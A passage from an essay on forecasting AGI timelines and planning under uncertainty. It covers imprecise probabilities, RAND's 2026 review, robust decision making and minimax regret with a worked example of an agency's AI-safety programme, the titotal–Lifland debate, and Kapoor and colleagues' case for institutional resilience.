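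Evidence can even widen the range. Suppose someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side, and then hides which side is heads. A person who knows nothing about the claim sees the coin land with the claim facing up. The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so that person's probability of heads widens from 50 per cent to the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. Staff surveys of coding uplift could similarly widen a timeline forecast if nobody knows how much staff overstate the uplift.

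Imprecise probabilities are most useful for showing which conclusions hold when the prior changes. They have been less successful as a complete guide to action. The philosopher Bradley, who defends them in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty, examined how they might apply to climate decisions and reached largely negative conclusions.

### What a careful forecast should publish

A forecaster should first define the coefficient. For algorithmic progress, this means stating the base year, the scale of training and whether the figure describes progress at the frontier or catching up to it. The forecaster should then give each input's range and its source, whether a measurement, a poll or a guess, and state which inputs the simulation links. They should also report each model structure's results before weighting them, and show the model's own output next to their adjusted view. The AI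 Futures Project already publishes that last comparison.

The forecast itself should be a distribution that includes the probability that AI does not reach the target within the period. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the Direct Approach's results so that the probabilities up to 2100 summed to 100 per cent, which excluded the possibility that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The corrected version gives a 57 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. Epoch AI recorded this change in a public log, along with bug fixes and changes to its growth rates, and other forecasters would do well to keep similar logs.

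No single year can replace the distribution. In one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from early 2026, which Ord uses as an example, the most likely year for AI to match top experts was 2028, but the chance of it happening by then was only 27 per cent. The median was 2030, and there was a 10 per cent chance of a date after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28 per cent for the current term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after and 24 for all later ones. Periods like these are more useful than a median to someone deciding when a policy has to be ready.

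A forecast should also include short-term predictions that could show it to be wrong, as Kokotajlo's August distribution did for AI's effect on the speed of research. It should report how much the headline probability changes under other reasonable priors.

For the problem used here, such a forecast might give a wait of 11.6 to 17.9 years if computation stays on trend and algorithms improve by 1.3x to 3.0x a year. The chance of waiting 14 years or less would be 18 to 59 per cent, depending on the prior. A 50 per cent chance of a thousandfold ceiling would raise the median from about 14 years to 16, and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent slowdown would raise the 95th percentile from about 17 years to 36.

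## Planning when no probability can be relied on

A government that accepts the last forecast, an 18 to 59 per cent chance of AI within 14 years, still has to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues devote much of RAND's 2026 review to that decision. They conclude that AGI forecasts are too weak to justify planning for one date but can still show what to prepare for.

### RAND's diagnosis

Sarma and colleagues object that the models are extremely sensitive to their inputs and that nobody has systematically replicated them. Competing groups of climate scientists spent decades building and comparing models, whereas one person or a small team built each of the best-known AI timeline models. Nobody can score forecasters on AGI itself, because it has not happened yet, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over. In a two-year experiment that the review cites, superforecasters underestimated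 AI's benchmark scores in both years, while machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second.

The outside checks done so far have depended on volunteers. Crox re-ran Davidson's model with new data, and titotal read the AI 2027 code line by line. These checks were cheap for what they achieved. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each, and the resulting corrections moved Lifland's median by 27 months. Sarma and colleagues want funders to make such work routine by paying for replications, for rival models with different equations, and for "red teams" that look for conditions under which a forecast breaks down.

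Their own review also needs checking. Language models drafted most of the text, and although every coauthor then reviewed every reference, several statements don't match their sources:

- The review's "most recent" large survey of AI researchers, with a median of 2047, dates from 2023. The summary defines the survey's target as machines that outperform people at every task, but later chapters define it as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.
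- It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, which Grace had shown to be a mistake.
- It attributes Cotra's 2022 move to 2040 partly to faster algorithmic progress than she had expected. Cotra said her changes came mostly from further thought and conversation.
- It credits updated trend data with moving Davidson's model from about 2040 to 2030. In Crox's re-run, the trend data alone gave late 2034, and a guessed input did the rest.

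The recommendations don't depend on any of these details. But the last two errors make the shift to earlier dates look better supported by measurement than it was, and Sarma and colleagues treat that shift as one of their most reliable signals.

### Scenarios and triggers

One suggestion is to use forecasts as military planners use the possibility of a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its probability. Forecasters should also estimate how the dates would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance.

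Governments that cannot rely on a probability should choose observable triggers for revising their plans. The review's two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. On METR's latest trend, in spring 2027 the best public models would reach a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person two working weeks (80 hours). Outsiders would struggle to see the second trigger happen because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR found informative.

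In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet policy hardly changed. They would use the indicators to organise regular reassessment, without committing anyone to a response in advance. Their proposal is realistic about governments, but if an indicator only starts a discussion, there may not be enough time left to act.

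### Robust decision making

Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that do reasonably well across many futures, but they don't develop one. Robust decision making is a procedure for finding such strategies. The planner lists some plans, tests each under many combinations of coefficients, and looks for those in which it fails. The planner then revises the plans to fix these failures where possible, and prefers one that performs acceptably across the whole range.

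Suppose an agency needs a programme for testing and securing advanced AI. The programme takes 18 months to set up and costs 5 units a year from the day work starts. If AGI arrives before it is ready, the loss is 100 units. The agency could start now, at the beginning of 2027, or in 2042, five years before the survey median. Or it could pay a small team 1 unit a year to watch AI progress, and start the programme when AGI is two orders of magnitude of effective compute away.

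As an example, the remaining gap could be 3, 5 or 8 orders of magnitude (about 5 of the usual 12 remain if growth has stayed on trend). Physical computation could grow 1.9-, 3.6- or 5-fold a year, and algorithms could improve 1.3-, 3- or 10-fold a year. A real study would use thousands of combinations, but even these 27 give arrival dates from late 2028 to 2047.

| Plan | Ready in time | Where it does badly |
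|---|---|---|
| Start now | 27 of 27 | Slow progress, when it costs up to 102 |
| Start in 2042 | 1 of 27 | Everywhere except the slowest case |
| Start at two orders of magnitude | 21 of 27 | Algorithms improve 10-fold and computation at least 3.6-fold |

The third plan fails when progress is fast, even if AGI is not especially close. AGI arrives about five years from now in two of the combinations. In one, the gap is 5 orders of magnitude and growth is at its usual rate, so the agency gets 23 months' notice. In the other, the gap is 8 orders of magnitude but algorithms improve tenfold a year, so the agency gets only 15 months' notice, which is too little. A forecast of the arrival date alone would not show this difference.

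The agency can fix the plan by starting at three orders of magnitude instead of two. The programme is then ready in all 27 cases, and the most expensive case costs 51, half as much as starting now. In the fastest case, however, the agency has only about three months to deliberate after the trigger. It also cannot observe the remaining gap directly, so it would have to rely on a substitute such as time horizons, and an error of one order of magnitude would bring back the original problem.

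### Expected value and minimax regret

The next table gives the total cost of each plan in three of the 27 futures. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Early (late 2028) | Middle (late 2031) | Late (2047) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 24 | 102 | 75 |
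| Start in 2042 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 90 |
| Start at two orders of magnitude | 107 | 13 | 41 | 97 |
| Start at three orders of magnitude | 10 | 16 | 51 | 24 |

Under minimax regret, starting now is the best of the three original plans. If the repaired plan is included, it is the best by a wide margin. Minimax regret doesn't require any probabilities, not even the sets of probabilities used in imprecise probability.

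Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but rough ones are enough here. Starting at two orders of magnitude is better on average than starting at three only if the chance of the early future is below about 4 to 9 per cent, depending on how the rest is divided between middle and late. Starting in 2042 is best only for someone who gives the late future at least a 78 per cent chance. Between those limits, people with very different forecasts should choose the same plan. The decision wouldn't change even if the chance of the early future fell from about 55 to 30 per cent, the size of the correction to the AI 2027 model.

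These results depend on invented costs. They also depend on which futures the planner includes, because minimax regret gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. If the agency leaves out tenfold algorithmic progress as unrealistic, starting at two orders of magnitude never fails, and its largest regret drops to 14, the lowest of the four. The planner therefore still has to judge whether tenfold progress is realistic enough to include, even without assigning it a probability.

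### Whether to act on weak models

The argument between titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters is partly about this choice. titotal had watched people base life decisions on a model with little evidence behind it. titotal argued that even the model's very wide distributions severely understated the uncertainty, and that precise yearly forecasts would make people overconfident and unprepared for events stranger than anyone had imagined. titotal declined to offer a rival model and advised readers to make plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire if they were badly wrong.

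In the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland replied that people cannot avoid relying on some timeline. His example is law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols because AGI is too speculative to consider is assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all such commitments is assuming that it may be near. He agreed that plans should be robust, but said this advice means little until people know which dates to allow for.

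Suppose a law degree takes three years and needs eight more to pay for itself. It then loses money if AGI arrives within eleven years and destroys lawyers' earnings. Someone who is extremely uncertain might give AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, which puts the risk at about 1 per cent. Someone else might give a fifth of the weight to company executives who expect AGI within a few years and the rest to that even spread, which puts the risk at about 21 per cent. Both could claim to be extremely uncertain, but the first has much more reason to enrol.

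Lifland is right about this. In the agency's problem, for example, dropping one value from the list changed which plan looked most robust. But titotal is right that many decisions don't need a year-by-year forecast. The agency only needed to know whether the chance of early arrival was above about 10 per cent, and a model can help establish that even if nobody should trust its median.

Lifland's main defence is that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. He uses models together with intuitive adjustments. The AI Futures Project also compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare without predicting how a war would go. The comparison works better for the AI 2027 story than for the timelines model, because a war game explores what might happen, while the model also estimated the probability of it happening by a given year, and titotal attacked those estimates.

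Some readers reason that because a forecast could be wrong, the future is uncertain, and so everything will carry on as normal. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He answers that a forecast can also be wrong by being too late, and that Cotra's growth rates were too low, which pushed her forecast later. He treats newer forecasts as fallible evidence that should move his views a little.

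The arithmetic largely supports him. Uncertainty about the growth rate stretches the late side of the distribution more than the early side, but it also makes early arrival more likely. If it raised the probability the agency assigns to the early future from 3 to 33 per cent, as a wider range did in the example of the two forecasters with the same median, the agency's plan would change.

Uncertainty doesn't justify every precaution. Sarma and colleagues note that anyone can defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made.

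### Institutions and resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the date of AGI a smaller role. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology advances. They therefore prioritise institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

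Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues agree with critics who reply that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They then ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators work. Such reforms would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045.

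This approach replaces one poorly known rate with another, the speed at which institutions adapt. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains from electric power lagged its adoption in American factories by two to four decades, but also that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Very capable AI might shorten the delay by helping organisations adopt it. Some dangers also don't depend on wide adoption. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if only one company has it.

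Kapoor and colleagues consider the possibility of a rapid feedback loop. They are setting up a research organisation whose work will include testing whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended research and tasks that a computer can check. This matters for time horizons because a computer can check most of METR's tasks.

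### Which decisions depend on the date

People who disagree about AI timelines can support the same policies without first settling the date. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists measures that both camps support, including independent audits, transparency from developers, and government capacity to track AI progress.

The next table extends RAND's classification of policies with the two examples above.

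| Decision | How much the date matters | What to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring people who can test AI systems | Little | Start now |
| Funding research and training researchers | Little | Continue steadily, since stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Security measures against dangerous abilities | Some, because preparation takes time | What models can do before release |
| Paying for retraining and unemployment support | Little | Job losses and changes in wages |
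| Setting up the systems that will deliver that support | Some, because legislation takes years | Start before the job losses |
| Starting the agency's full programme | A lot | A trigger that leaves enough time |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | A lot | The chance of early arrival |
| Beginning a long professional degree | A lot | The chance of AGI before it pays off |

The date matters most for decisions that are expensive, hard to reverse, and worthwhile only if AI arrives within a certain period. Waiting for better evidence can help with such decisions if enough time remains to act on it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend won't be finished if AGI arrives within a few years, so they advise starting at once with the measures that governments can carry out quickly.
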